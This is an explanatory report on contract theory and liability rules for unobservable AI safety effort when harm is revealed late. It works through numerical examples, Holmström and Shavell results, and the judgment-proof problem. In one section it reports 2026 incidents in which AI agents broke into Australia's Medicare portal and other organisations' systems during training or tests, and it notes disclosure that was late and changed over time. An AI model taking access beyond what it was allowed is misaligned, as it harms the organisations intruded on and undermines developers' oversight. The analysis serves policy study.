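# Contracts for unobservable AI safety effort when harms are revealed late

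## The contracting problem: what is hidden and when harm shows

Contract theory, a branch of economics, studies how one party can use payments to get another to act in its interest when it cannot see everything the other does or knows. The usual examples are employers and workers, or insurers and drivers. AI safety has a similar structure. A company that trains and sells an AI system can spend money on testing it, guarding it against misuse and monitoring what it does, but the regulators, customers and bystanders who would suffer if the system caused harm cannot see most of that spending. If the company skimps, nothing may go wrong for years. The problem is to find a payment rule, set in advance, that makes skimping unprofitable for the company even though the spending is hidden and the harm may come late.

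In this literature, "contract" has a broad meaning. It covers service agreements and insurance policies, but also laws that make developers liable for damage, because such laws tie what a developer pays to something others can observe.

### Principal and agent

The principal sets the contract or rule and either bears the harm or represents those who do. The agent chooses how much effort to put into safety. Here the principal is typically a regulator, a customer or the public, and the agent is an AI developer. Some researchers treat the AI system itself as the agent. For example, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as an open problem which of an AI system's actions a contract can cover.

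Hidden effort, or moral hazard, is a choice by the agent that the principal cannot observe or prove. A regulator who suspects but cannot prove that a developer cut its testing short has no basis for a penalty. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of a provider that bills by the token (a short chunk of text) and so gains from padding its AI's answers, when much of what an AI agent does on a job is invisible to the client.

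Hidden information, or adverse selection, is a fact that the agent knows before contracting and the principal does not, such as how risky the agent's system is. The two problems often occur together. In the formal model of Zhang and colleagues, an agent has a type θ (how capable it is) and, after accepting a contract, chooses an action a (how hard it works). The principal sees only the value of the finished job, Z(θ, a), which also depends partly on luck, so the payment can depend only on Z. In AI safety, a bad outcome could likewise come from a careless developer, a dangerous system or misfortune, and the principal cannot tell which from the outcome alone.

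Two conditions decide whether a contract works. The incentive constraint requires that the agent do at least as well by taking the desired effort as by any alternative. For example, a developer that would save $10 million by skipping its tests must expect to lose at least that much by skipping them. The participation constraint requires that the agent prefer the contract to walking away, which for a developer may mean turning down a customer or keeping its product out of a country. In the textbook model in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), the participation constraint always holds because payments go only from principal to agent and the agent can always do nothing at no cost. Safety contracts usually rely on penalties, so they may violate this constraint. A developer that faces a large enough expected penalty may stay out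 of a market where its product would have done more good than harm.

The first best is the outcome the parties would choose if they could observe effort and information and enforce contracts based on them. The second best is the best outcome achievable given what is hidden. The gap between them depends a good deal on limited liability, which caps what the agent can be made to lose. Dütting and colleagues set that cap at zero, so their principal can withhold a reward but cannot impose fines. For an AI developer, the more natural cap is the value of the assets a court can reach.

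A bound of this kind can give the agent a rent, meaning a payment beyond what it needs to participate, because of what it can hide. The same survey illustrates this with a small example. An agent picks one of three actions, which cost it 0, 1 and 2 and bring the principal 0, 4 and 6 on average. The surplus is therefore 0, 3 or 4, and the costliest action is the first best. The principal sees only whether the result is worth 0, 1 or 7, and the result of 7 has probability 5/6 under the costliest action and 1/2 under the middle one. The cheapest contract that induces the costliest action pays 3 when the result is 7 and nothing otherwise. The agent then expects to receive 2.5 for an action that costs it 2, so its rent is 0.5. The principal can't recover that 0.5 by cutting the payment, because below 3 the agent switches to the middle action. In this example hidden effort changes only how the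 surplus is divided. In other cases the rent can be so large that the principal does better to accept less effort, and then the second best also has a smaller total surplus than the first best.

### From contract to payment

*Algorithmic Contract Theory*, a survey by Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024), describes the standard order of events. The principal offers a contract, the agent accepts or refuses it, the agent takes a hidden action, and the principal pays as soon as the outcome arrives. For example, a website owner can count visitors within the month and pay the designer accordingly.

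Safety effort stretches this out. The sequence runs:

1. Contract: the principal fixes the rule.
2. Effort: the developer takes precautions or skips them.
3. Deployment: the developer releases the system.
4. Harm: something goes wrong, or nothing does.
5. Detection: somebody notices the harm.
6. Proof: the principal establishes what happened and who caused it, to the standard that the contract or a court demands.
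7. Payment: money changes hands.

The revelation lag is the time from the agent's choice of effort (step two) to when the principal can prove the harm and charge the agent for it (step six).

A delay before harm appears can make it impossible for a contract to induce care. Dütting and colleagues report a 1991 result by Hermalin and Katz that no contract can induce an action if the agent could get exactly the same odds over outcomes at lower cost, either by taking another action or by randomising among others. Suppose a contract must make its final payment in year two, but harm cannot come to light before year five. In year two, the careful developer and the careless one have identical records, and the careless one has spent less. The theorem implies that no bonus or fine payable then, whatever its size, will make a developer careful. The principal has to wait or find an earlier signal that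 differs between the two.

### Four sources of the lag

Splitting the lag by cause is useful because a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. Harm can occur late, or it can occur early and go undetected. The agent can also know of the harm and conceal it. Once the harm is widely known, attribution and court proceedings take more time.

Three incidents in 2026 provide evidence about how long detection and disclosure take once something has gone wrong. They provide little evidence about how long a released system takes to go wrong, because in all three cases the harm came before deployment. In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says this happened "during internal training and evaluation", and IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do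 better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the model was an experimental one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Models from Anthropic and Google broke into the systems of three organisations each during hacking exercises that an outside security firm, Irregular, ran in test environments with an internet connection accidentally left open.

| | OpenAI (Medicare portal) | Anthropic | Google |
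|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 19 June, Australian time | April for the earliest | May |
| Developer learns of it | by 12 August | 24 July | end of July |
| Developer tells those affected | 10 September | 27 July | no date reported |
| Public learns of it | 24 September | 30 July | 18 September |
| Setting | internal training and evaluation | outside firm's test | outside firm's test |

Most of the OpenAI dates in the table come from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges into a timeline. Most of the Anthropic dates come from the Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations*, and the Google dates come from Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026).

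None of these cases illustrates harm that occurs late, since each intrusion took place during the test or training run. In a hypothetical case of late harm, a developer skips its checks on whether a model can help with weapons and publishes the model for anyone to download, and four years later somebody uses it for that purpose. During those four years, there is no harm to detect and nobody is concealing anything.

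Late detection accounts for nearly all of Anthropic's delay. About three months passed between the first intrusion and its discovery. O'Neill and Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor the organisations concerned had noticed anything in that time. The Medicare intrusion went unnoticed for up to 54 days. Jose and Thomas (2026) reported in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* that Australia's own systems failed to catch it, and that the Prime Minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why.

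All three cases came to light because of a single conspicuous event, the July break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a US technology company. OpenAI then went back through its earlier runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) refers to OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, and two days after that disclosure Anthropic began a review that covered 141,006 test runs. Irregular told Google at the end of the month. Without the break-in, the detection lag would probably have been longer, perhaps much longer. O'Neill and Ghaffary wrote that Anthropic also conceded it could have done more to review network logs and transcripts. Log review matters for contract design because it costs money and outsiders cannot see whether a developer does it. The effort that shortens the lag is therefore also hidden, and a developer that expects to pay for whatever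 it finds has a reason not to look.

Late disclosure is a different failing, because the developer already holds the evidence. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August but did not write to the Australian government until 29 days later. It sent the message to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and Information Age reports that nobody at the responsible agency opened it for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office heard about a week after that. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

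Google's delay was different because it had known about the incidents since the end of July. *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that Google says it made sure the three companies knew too. Google did not tell the public because, in its view, the models had done no damage, and it confirmed the incidents only when the Wall Street Journal reported them some seven weeks later. Whether disclosure was late therefore depends on who the principal is. The relevant date for a company that bought protection by contract is the day Google notified it, while for a regulator acting for the public it is 18 September. Anthropic told those affected within three days of finding the intrusions and published within six.

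Even after a developer admits to an incident, someone still has to establish what happened, whether it broke a rule and how much damage it did. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not confirm until 15 September that the weakness OpenAI had described was real. OpenAI's account also changed. Its email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September, as IT-Online reproduces it, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. For another affected site, run by the health department of the state of Victoria, OpenAI said it was unclear how much of the data should have been public, so it was also unclear whether part of the episode was a breach.

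Attribution was still unusually easy here because the responsible party, OpenAI, came forward. If it had stayed silent, Australia would have had to discover the intrusion and then trace it to a training run in another country. The 2026 incidents provide no data on court delays. By the start of December, the Medicare case had led to a government taskforce, a rapid review by agencies and talk of AI safety legislation in 2027, but none of these makes anyone pay for the harm.

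### A running example

We can compare contracts using one set of numbers, with all sums in millions of dollars. A developer is about to release a system and can take precautions that cost 10. The system causes a harm of 1,000 with probability 5% if the developer skips the precautions and 2% if it takes them. Both sides know these figures and care only about expected values, and the release goes ahead with or without the precautions.

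Precautions cost 10 and reduce expected harm from 50 to 20. Effort is therefore efficient, because it saves 30 in expected harm and leaves society 20 better off after the cost.

The principal learns little from any single case. Of a hundred developers that skip the precautions, 95 cause no harm and look like the careful ones. Two in a hundred careful developers cause the harm anyway. The likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable an observed history is under one effort level than under another, is only 2.5 for harm (5% against 2%). If half of all developers skipped the precautions, a principal that observed only the harm should put the probability that the developer had skipped them at about 71%.

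In the version with a lag, the principal can prove the harm only after 5 years. Society discounts the future at 5% a year and the developer at 15%, both continuously compounded. The developer's higher rate reflects costly capital, impatient investors and the chance that the company will no longer exist. The 5-year lag is an assumption. It is far longer than the few months in the 2026 incidents, to allow for harm that occurs late and for slow courts.

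If the harm also occurs in year five, its present value to society is multiplied by e^(−0.05 × 5), or about 0.78. The saving of 30 shrinks to about 23.4, still more than twice the cost of the precautions.

The general condition is short. Write c for the cost of effort, H for the harm, p₀ and p₁ for its probability without and with effort, r for society's discount rate and t for the number of years until the harm occurs. Effort is efficient when

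(p₀ − p₁) × H × e^(−rt) ≥ c.

With the numbers above, the condition holds until t reaches about 22 years. If effort can take many levels rather than two, the efficient level minimizes the cost of effort plus the discounted expected harm.

The date in this condition is when the harm occurs, not when it is proved. Late occurrence is the only one of the four sources of lag that makes precautions worth less to society. If the harm occurs in the first week but cannot be proved for five years, effort still saves nearly the full 30, and using 23.4 understates its value. The developer, however, discounts from the date of proof, because its concern is the charge, which comes only after proof, whatever caused the delay. A dollar that the developer must pay in year five counts for about 47 cents in its decision today, compared with 78 cents at society's discount rate.

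## Contracts that achieve efficient effort when penalties are unlimited

A principal that never observes the developer's effort can still get the efficient amount of it by making the developer pay for all of the harm. This works if the developer is risk-neutral (it cares only about expected values), can pay any sum, and pays as soon as harm occurs.

### Full liability

Under this rule, which lawyers call strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the damage, however careful they were. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005), a survey of the economics of accident law, gives the argument for it. Let x be spending on care and p(x) the probability of a harm h. The efficient x minimises x + p(x)h. A developer that must pay h whenever harm occurs has expected costs equal to this sum, so the x that minimises its costs is also the efficient one, and the court needs to observe only the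 harm.

In the running example with no delay, a liability of 1,000 makes effort worth 30 to the developer, who pays 10 for it. Society has the same benefit and cost.

A smaller penalty would also work here. Precautions cut the probability of harm by three percentage points, so any penalty above about 333 makes them worth more than 10 to the developer. But a principal that picks 400 is relying on its knowledge that precautions cost 10. If they cost 20, they are still efficient, but a penalty of 400 makes them worth only 12 to the developer, who skips them. With a penalty of 3,000, the developer would spend up to 90 to prevent 30 of expected harm. A penalty equal to the harm leads the developer to take precautions whenever they cost less than the expected harm they prevent, and the principal can set it without knowing anything about the developer's technology.

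In a contract, full liability is known as selling the project to the agent. The agent pays the principal a fixed price and keeps everything the project yields, including losses. Because the agent owes the same price whatever happens, the price divides the surplus without affecting effort. In the earlier example with three possible actions, the principal had to leave the agent a rent of 0.5. If the principal instead sells the project for 4, the agent breaks even by taking the costliest action (a result worth 6 on average, minus 2 for effort and 4 for the price) and loses money on either of the others. The principal gets 4 rather than 3.5, and the agent gets no rent. However, one time in six the agent will have paid 4 for a result worth only 1, so the sale works only if the agent can bear that loss.

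*A Principal-Agent Model for Ethical AI* (Yoo and Giannetti, 2024) applies the same idea to AI developers. The user of an AI system is the principal, and the developer chooses between a high and a low level of "ethical alignment", with the high level taking more effort. The user can't see this choice but can see the benefit π that the system produces, which depends on alignment and luck. The user offers to pay the developer π − α, where α is fixed. Because the developer then receives the full benefit of better alignment and bears its full cost, it picks the level the user would have specified if alignment had been visible. The user sets α as high as the developer will accept, and both sides' expected payoffs are the same as if effort were observable.

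The proof is the standard textbook one with new labels, and it provides no evidence that real developers satisfy its assumptions. The model has a single period and puts no limit on the developer's losses. Because π is the benefit to the user, it excludes harm to bystanders unless some law makes the user pay for that harm. Without such a law, a developer that "buys" π from the user has no reason to prevent it.

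### What a self-interested principal offers

A principal that can induce efficient effort may prefer not to. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, show this in a model where a client gives a job to an AI agent. The agent decides which large language model (LLM) to run and how many tokens to use, and the client sees only the quality of the result. The client pays the agent a share α of the result's value.

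Quality rises with the number of tokens but levels off at a ceiling M. Each language model has a threshold τ = c/(Mk), where c is the cost per token and k measures how fast quality approaches the ceiling. If the agent's share α is below τ, the agent uses no tokens. Above τ, the agent delivers quality M(1 − τ/α).

The agent spends the efficient number of tokens only when α is 1, which means it keeps the full value of its work and the client gets nothing. With one language model available, the client does best by offering the agent a share of √τ, which is always below 1. If τ is 0.04, the client offers a share of 0.2, and quality reaches 80% of the ceiling instead of the efficient 96%. Total surplus is about 11% lower than it could be, but the client keeps most of it.

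A low share can also lead the agent to run a cheaper, weaker language model. When Sreenivas and Larson let a learning algorithm choose between a small and a larger Llama model for mathematics problems, it switched to the larger one at a share of about 0.41, close to the 0.37 predicted by theory.

The inefficiency disappears if the client can charge the agent a fee in advance. Sreenivas and Larson find that the client then sets the agent's share, α, to 1 and takes the whole surplus through the fee. If the agent cannot pay a fee, the client goes back to offering a share below 1. The loss therefore comes from the client's inability to collect up front, not from hidden effort alone.

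The model is about the quality of answers, but this distinction carries over to safety. The efficient contract maximizes total surplus, while a self-interested principal offers the contract that leaves the most for itself. A customer that has to pay for safety out of its own profit margin may choose less than the efficient amount. A legislature has more freedom to choose the efficient rule, at least if it gives equal weight to a dollar for a developer and a dollar for a victim.

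### Risk aversion

Full liability is less attractive if the developer is risk-averse, meaning it would give up some expected income to avoid uncertainty. In the running example, even a careful developer has a 2% chance of a bill for 1,000. A large company with diversified shareholders may be nearly indifferent to that risk, but founders whose wealth is all in one start-up will not be. They will want compensation for bearing it, which is a real cost of the contract. If effort were observable, a risk-neutral principal could avoid this cost by paying a flat fee for careful work and carrying the risk itself.

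Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, works out the best compromise between insurance and incentives. The version for two effort levels, from Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, is easier to read. With a risk-neutral principal, the best contract satisfies

1 / u′(s(x)) = λ + μ × [1 − f_L(x) / f_H(x)].

Here s(x) is the agent's pay after outcome x, and u′ is the value to the agent of one more dollar, which falls as the agent gets richer. The fraction f_L(x)/f_H(x) is the likelihood of x under low effort divided by its likelihood under high effort. The positive constants λ and μ take whatever values make the agent willing to sign and to work.

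If an outcome is equally likely under both effort levels, the bracket is zero and the agent gets base pay. Pay falls below the base after outcomes that are more likely under low effort and rises above it after outcomes that are more likely under high effort. In the running example, the bracket is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5 after harm and 1 − 0.95/0.98, or about +0.03, after no harm. A risk-averse developer would therefore face a large deduction in the rare cases of harm and receive a small bonus otherwise.

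Holmström points out that the best contract, oddly, has the form it would have if the principal were a statistician using the outcome to infer what the agent did. In the model she has nothing to infer, because she designed the contract so that the agent works hard.

In an example from the 1979 paper, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. With observable effort, the owner would pay a flat wage of 1/4 and the repairman would supply effort of 1. When the owner sees only when the machine breaks down, the best contract pays (1/4 + x/2)² for a machine that runs for time x, and effort falls to 1/2. The paper's measure of joint welfare drops from 3/4 to 9/16, a loss of a quarter.

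Shavell concludes that damages in accident law should be lower than the harm when injurers are risk-averse and cannot insure. Cutting liability slightly below the full harm noticeably reduces the injurer's risk, and the small drop in care does society almost no harm because care was already close to efficient. The running example has only two effort levels, so the principal could cut liability a long way, perhaps to around 333, before a mildly risk-averse developer stopped taking precautions. To do that safely, however, the principal would need to know what precautions cost.

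Risk aversion also changes how the penalty should vary with the size of the harm. Holmström shows that if care affects only whether an accident happens, not how bad it is, the insured person should pay a fixed deductible and a risk-neutral insurer should cover the rest. The size of the damage then gives no further information about care, so charging more for a bigger accident adds risk without improving incentives. Many AI precautions, such as monitoring that stops a misbehaving system early, do limit the damage, and for these the penalty should rise with the harm.

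### Rare and severe penalties

*The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (Mirrlees, 1999) gives conditions under which contracts based only on outcomes come arbitrarily close to the first best, which suggests that the cost of risk aversion could be made as small as we like. These contracts pay a flat wage almost always and impose a terrible penalty after extremely bad outcomes.

A simpler case in Holmström's lecture shows why this might work. Suppose an agent who puts in effort e produces an outcome that is equally likely to fall anywhere between e and e + 1. An outcome below the efficient level of effort then proves that the agent shirked. The principal can threaten a harsh penalty for such outcomes, and the threat costs nothing because an agent who puts in the efficient effort will never suffer it.

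In Mirrlees's case, the outcome is effort plus a random error with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Any outcome is possible for a careful agent, but very low outcomes are so much more likely under low effort that they are close to proof of it. The principal can lower the cut-off for the penalty and raise the penalty enough to maintain the incentive for high effort. The table illustrates this with the smallest penalties that induce high effort. Outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 under high effort and 0 under low effort. Penalties are measured in units of utility, and the cost of effort is 1.

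| Penalty if outcome is below | Chance under low effort | Chance under high effort | Ratio of the chances | Penalty needed | Expected penalty for a careful agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 2.3% | 7 | 7.4 | 0.17 |
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.003% | 43 | 759 | 0.024 |
| −5 | 0.00003% | 0.0000001% | 290 | 3.5 million | 0.003 |

The last column shows what the principal must compensate the agent for. It equals the cost of effort divided by (ratio − 1), so it shrinks towards zero only because the ratio grows without limit. As the cut-off falls, the careful agent's position approaches a safe flat wage.

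The running example has no such tail, because its only bad outcome is the harm, which is 2.5 times as likely under low effort. Even the smallest penalty that works, about 333, costs a careful developer 10/1.5, or about 6.7, in expectation. If the principal made the penalty a hundred times larger but imposed it in only one case of harm in a hundred, the expected cost to the careful developer would still be 6.7, and a risk-averse developer would be worse off. A larger penalty helps only if it is tied to more conclusive evidence of low effort, so to use Mirrlees's argument, a principal would need to find some outcome that careful developers practically never produce.

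The argument also requires unlimited penalties, but developers have finite assets. Holmström, who calls the example "extremely unrealistic", adds that the scheme works badly if the agent learns something before choosing effort. For example, a salesperson who has already reached the target for a monthly bonus may delay further sales until the next month. Similarly, a developer could stop taking care once it saw that it had safely passed the contract's cut-off.

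Linear contracts, under which the agent's pay changes by the same amount for each extra unit of output, avoid this problem. With normal errors and a standard form of risk aversion, the agent's best share of each extra unit is

α* = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″),

where r is the agent's risk aversion, σ² is the variance of the error and c″ measures how steeply the marginal cost of effort rises. If rσ²c″ equals 1, the agent should bear half of any gain or loss. A risk-neutral agent has r = 0 and should bear all of it, which is the full-liability result again.

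### Strict liability and negligence

Courts more often apply negligence, under which the injurer pays only if it took less care than a standard set by the court. Shavell shows that this rule also produces efficient care if the court sets the standard at the efficient level. In the running example, a developer that spends 10 on the precautions owes nothing, while one that skips them expects to pay 50.

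A negligence rule is hard to apply because the court must work out how much care was efficient and then establish how much the developer took. But effort that a regulator cannot see in advance may leave records that a court can demand after an accident. If the court never blames a careful developer, it has to catch only one in five of the careless developers that cause harm, because 20% of 50 is 10.

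Mistakes about the standard are more dangerous. Suppose the court demands precautions that cost 40 and, like those in the example, reduce expected harm by only 30. The developer will comply, because 40 is less than 50, and society is 10 worse off than if the developer had done nothing. Under strict liability the developer would refuse to spend the 40.

Some kinds of care also leave no record. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court may be able to establish that a developer ran a particular safety test, but probably not how hard its staff looked for problems the test would miss. A court cannot include care it cannot observe in the negligence standard, so a negligence rule gives the developer no reason to take that care, whereas strict liability does.

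The rules also differ in how they affect the decision to release a system. Suppose the developer can choose whether to release a system worth 25, all of which goes to the developer. Even with precautions, the release costs society 30 (10 for the precautions and 20 in expected harm), so the developer should not release it. Under strict liability the developer bears the full 30 and holds the system back, but under negligence a developer that takes the precautions bears only the 10 and releases it.

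Strict liability can lead to a worse outcome than negligence when the developer captures only part of the system's value. If the system is worth 60 to society but earns the developer 25, strict liability keeps a useful product off the market, while negligence allows its release. The choice between the rules for AI therefore depends largely on how the benefits that developers cannot charge for compare with the harm that remains after reasonable care.

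Negligence leaves the remaining risk with victims, since nobody compensates them when the developer was careful. It therefore allocates risk better than strict liability when developers are more risk-averse than victims and neither side can insure. Strict liability in its simplest form gives victims who expect full compensation no reason to protect themselves. For example, a business customer might give an AI agent far more access to its systems than the job requires. Courts can deal with this by denying compensation to careless victims, but then they have to judge the victim's care.

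The efficiency results also ignore legal costs, which estimates cited by Shavell put at a dollar or more for each dollar that victims receive. If that held in the running example, each case of harm would cost society 2,000 rather than 1,000. Precautions, expected harm and expected legal costs would then total 10 + 2% of 2,000, or 50, the same as society loses with no liability and no care. The estimates cover accident claims in general, and a single claim for a billion dollars would probably cost much less per dollar. Strict liability leads to more lawsuits than negligence does, but each suit is less expensive, and Shavell sees no general reason to expect either rule to be cheaper overall.

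## When the developer cannot pay for the harm

Full liability works only if the developer can pay for the harm, which is 1,000 in the running example. A developer with 200 in assets loses 200 if the harm occurs, whatever a court awards, so the other 800 has no effect on its decisions. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it has too few reachable assets to pay for the harm it may cause.

### The judgment-proof threshold

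Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, adds one change to the standard accident model. The injurer's payment after an accident cannot exceed its assets A, so the sum it minimises, spending on care plus expected payments, becomes

x + p(x) × min(h, A).

If A is at least h, nothing changes. If A is smaller, the injurer behaves as if the harm were only A. It stops adding care once another dollar of care would cut its expected payment by less than a dollar, even though that dollar would still cut expected harm by more than a dollar. Care rises with assets, and an injurer with few enough assets takes none.

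In the running example, precautions cost 10 and cut the probability of harm by three percentage points. A developer with 200 in assets can pay at most 200 if harm occurs, so precautions save it an expected 3% of 200, or 6, and it skips them. Precautions are worthwhile only for a developer with assets of at least 10/0.03, or about 333, which is also the smallest penalty that works when the developer can pay any sum. Raising the award to 3,000 would not change the decision of the developer with 200, because it would still pay only 200.

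The example gives a more favorable result than the general model because it has only two levels of effort. In the example, a developer with 400 takes full precautions, even though 600 of the victims' losses would go unpaid. When a developer can choose any level of care, one with less than the full 1,000 normally takes somewhat too little.

Limited assets also distort the decision to release. If a developer has assets of 200 and skips the precautions, it expects to pay 10 in compensation, while the expected harm is 50. It will therefore release any system that earns it more than 10. If the system earns 25 and benefits nobody else, the developer gains 15 on average and victims lose 40 after compensation. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

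A negligence rule lowers the asset threshold for taking precautions to 10/0.05, or 200. A developer that takes the required precautions owes nothing, so spending 10 removes the whole 5% chance of losing its assets. Under strict liability, the same spending cuts that chance by only three percentage points. A developer with assets of 250 therefore takes the precautions under negligence but not under strict liability. Negligence still has its drawbacks, such as the difficulty of proving care that leaves no record.

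A regulator could instead allow only developers with at least 333 in assets to release systems. Shavell objects that such a rule excludes firms that could pay for the expected harm but not for the actual harm. A developer with 100 could cover 10 for precautions and 20 in expected damages, and its system might be well worth releasing. Compulsory insurance is one way to allow that developer to release its system.

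Shavell assumes that care requires effort rather than money. If care costs money, it also reduces the assets that victims can claim. Miceli and Segerson (2002) show in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers* that a dollar of care then costs the injurer only 1 − p(x) dollars, because with probability p(x) the dollar would have gone to a victim anyway. When accidents are likely, this discount can be large enough to make an injurer with limited assets take too much care. When harms are rare, it has little effect, and in the running example it lowers the threshold only from 333 to 327.

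### Paying for the absence of harm

If the developer has too little to lose, the principal can promise it a bonus that it receives only if no harm occurs. Suppose a developer with no assets collects the bonus with probability 98% if it is careful and 95% if it is careless. Effort then raises its expected payment by 3% of the bonus, so the bonus must again be about 333 to make effort worthwhile.

The principal expects to pay 98% of that, or about 327. The developer spends 10 on precautions and keeps a rent of about 317. In return, expected harm falls by 30.

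The rent is so large because a developer that skips the precautions still collects 333 in 95 cases out of 100, which is worth 317 to it. To induce care, the contract has to leave a careful developer at least as well off.

A contract can put the developer's own assets at risk and also pay a bonus. A developer that stands to lose 200 of its own needs a bonus of only about 133, and its rent, after effort and expected damages, is about 117. Over this range, each extra dollar of reachable assets saves the principal a dollar of rent. The principal could also try to recover the rent by charging for the contract in advance, much as a bond would, but a developer that could pay 317 in advance would not be short of assets.

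With these numbers, a self-interested principal would rather accept the extra 30 of expected harm. A government might care less about the rent, since it is a transfer and not a loss to society. But it would still have to raise the money through taxes, and would be offering 317 to anyone who released a system, even a useless one.

The logic resembles a result about borrowing from Innes (1990), which *Strategic Judgment Proofing* (Che and Spier, 2008) describes. An entrepreneur needs a fixed sum from investors, whose return must never fall as profits rise. Of the standard financial contracts, debt gives the entrepreneur the best incentive to make the venture valuable, because a borrower keeps every dollar above the fixed amount it owes and gets nothing if the venture does badly. The bonus likewise rewards the developer only in the good outcome.

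### Rare harms need large stakes

Penalties and bonuses obey the same condition. Call the developer's stake the difference between what it has if no harm occurs and what it has if harm does. Effort then requires

stake ≥ c / (p₀ − p₁),

which is the cost of effort divided by the reduction in the probability of harm. The size of the harm does not appear in the condition, but its rarity does. In each row of this table the precautions cost 10 and save 30 in expected harm.

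| Probability of harm without and with precautions | Harm | Stake needed | Rent if the whole stake is a bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 2% | 1,000 | 333 | 317 |
| 0.5% and 0.2% | 10,000 | 3,333 | 3,317 |
| 0.05% and 0.02% | 100,000 | 33,333 | 33,317 |

Precautions benefit society equally in the first and last rows, but the developer must have a hundred times as much to lose in the last row.

The stake is a third of the harm in every row because the precautions cost a third of what they save. Precautions that cost less relative to what they save require a smaller stake. With 200 to lose and a possible harm of 1,000, a developer still takes any precaution that saves society at least five times its cost. A developer with limited assets therefore drops the expensive precautions first. It might keep a cheap filter on its system's answers but refuse to delay a release by six months for testing.

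### Putting assets out of reach

So far the developer's assets have been treated as fixed, but its owners can change them. Taxi and livery accidents in New York City rose by 41% in the 1990s, and many victims who won in court could not collect. Che and Spier describe how taxi owners protected their wealth. Owners often borrowed so much against their main asset, the medallion (a licence worth about $275,000), that little remained for a victim to seize. Owners of large fleets also split them into companies with two or three medallions each.

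In Che and Spier's numerical example, an entrepreneur borrows $300 to buy a medallion, which keeps its value and brings in $200. An accident costs a victim $1,000. Taking care costs the entrepreneur $18 and cuts the probability of an accident from 20% to 10%.

If the lender's claim on the medallion ranks ahead of the victim's, the loan is safe. Assuming no inflation, and no interest except to cover risk, the lender asks for only $300 back. The owner has the $200 of income to lose, so care is worth $20 to him, and he takes it. If the victim's claim ranks ahead of the lender's, the lender may lose its money, so it asks for about $333. The owner then has only $167 to lose, so care is worth $16.70 to him, and he skips it.

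So for a loan of a given size, ranking the lender first leads to more care. But the owner also chooses the size of the loan. He can borrow another $200 against the income, spend it, and have nothing left to lose. In Che and Spier's general model, an unregulated firm borrows against its entire future cash flow and takes no care, even if it could otherwise have paid for the worst possible harm.

That extreme result depends on owners being able to take the borrowed money out quickly and at no cost, but a milder version still removes the incentive in the running example. A developer with 500 in assets takes the precautions. If it borrows 300 against its data centres and pays it out as a dividend, it has 200 left and skips them.

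Che and Spier propose letting lenders rank ahead of victims only up to a limit, which would be $300 in the taxi example. The owner can then borrow cheaply what the business needs, but borrowing more no longer protects him. Ranking victims first without any limit also stops the excessive borrowing, and it produces efficient care if the firm can repay its loan and still cover the worst harm. Otherwise, the higher interest reduces care, as it did with the $333 loan.

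A revelation lag also lets owners close the company before anyone can prove the harm. Hansmann and Kraakman (1991), in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, point out that American state law commonly lets claimants pursue shareholders for three to five years after a company dissolves, and that the period in Delaware was three years when they wrote. In the lagged version of the running example, nobody can prove the harm until the fifth year. Under a three-year rule, owners who dissolved the developer one year after release would be safe from the fourth year on. A buyer that takes over the whole business may inherit its liabilities, but owners can often avoid this by selling the assets separately.

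### Evidence from hazardous industries

In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Alberini and Austin (1999) report in *Accidents Waiting to Happen* that pesticide dust covered the plant's floor and that fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fined the company $3.8 million, but the company never paid because by then it was worth $32.

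Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for the same behaviour across the American economy. They studied hazards that cause disease long after exposure. Large damages give firms a strong reason to avoid paying, and the delay gives them many ways to do it. Ringleb and Wiggins hypothesised that large companies would move dangerous tasks into small firms, and tested this with regressions on the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980. Their book chapter of the same name links the timing to changes in liability rules in the early 1970s. According to Che and Spier, Ringleb and Wiggins attributed a 20% increase in the number of small corporations to large companies moving risky work out.

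The number is suggestive, but the entry of new firms is an indirect measure of evasion. Hansmann and Kraakman note that the study does not report how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones rather than independent. Greater liability can also change prices and costs in ways that attract small firms even when every firm can pay for the harm it causes.

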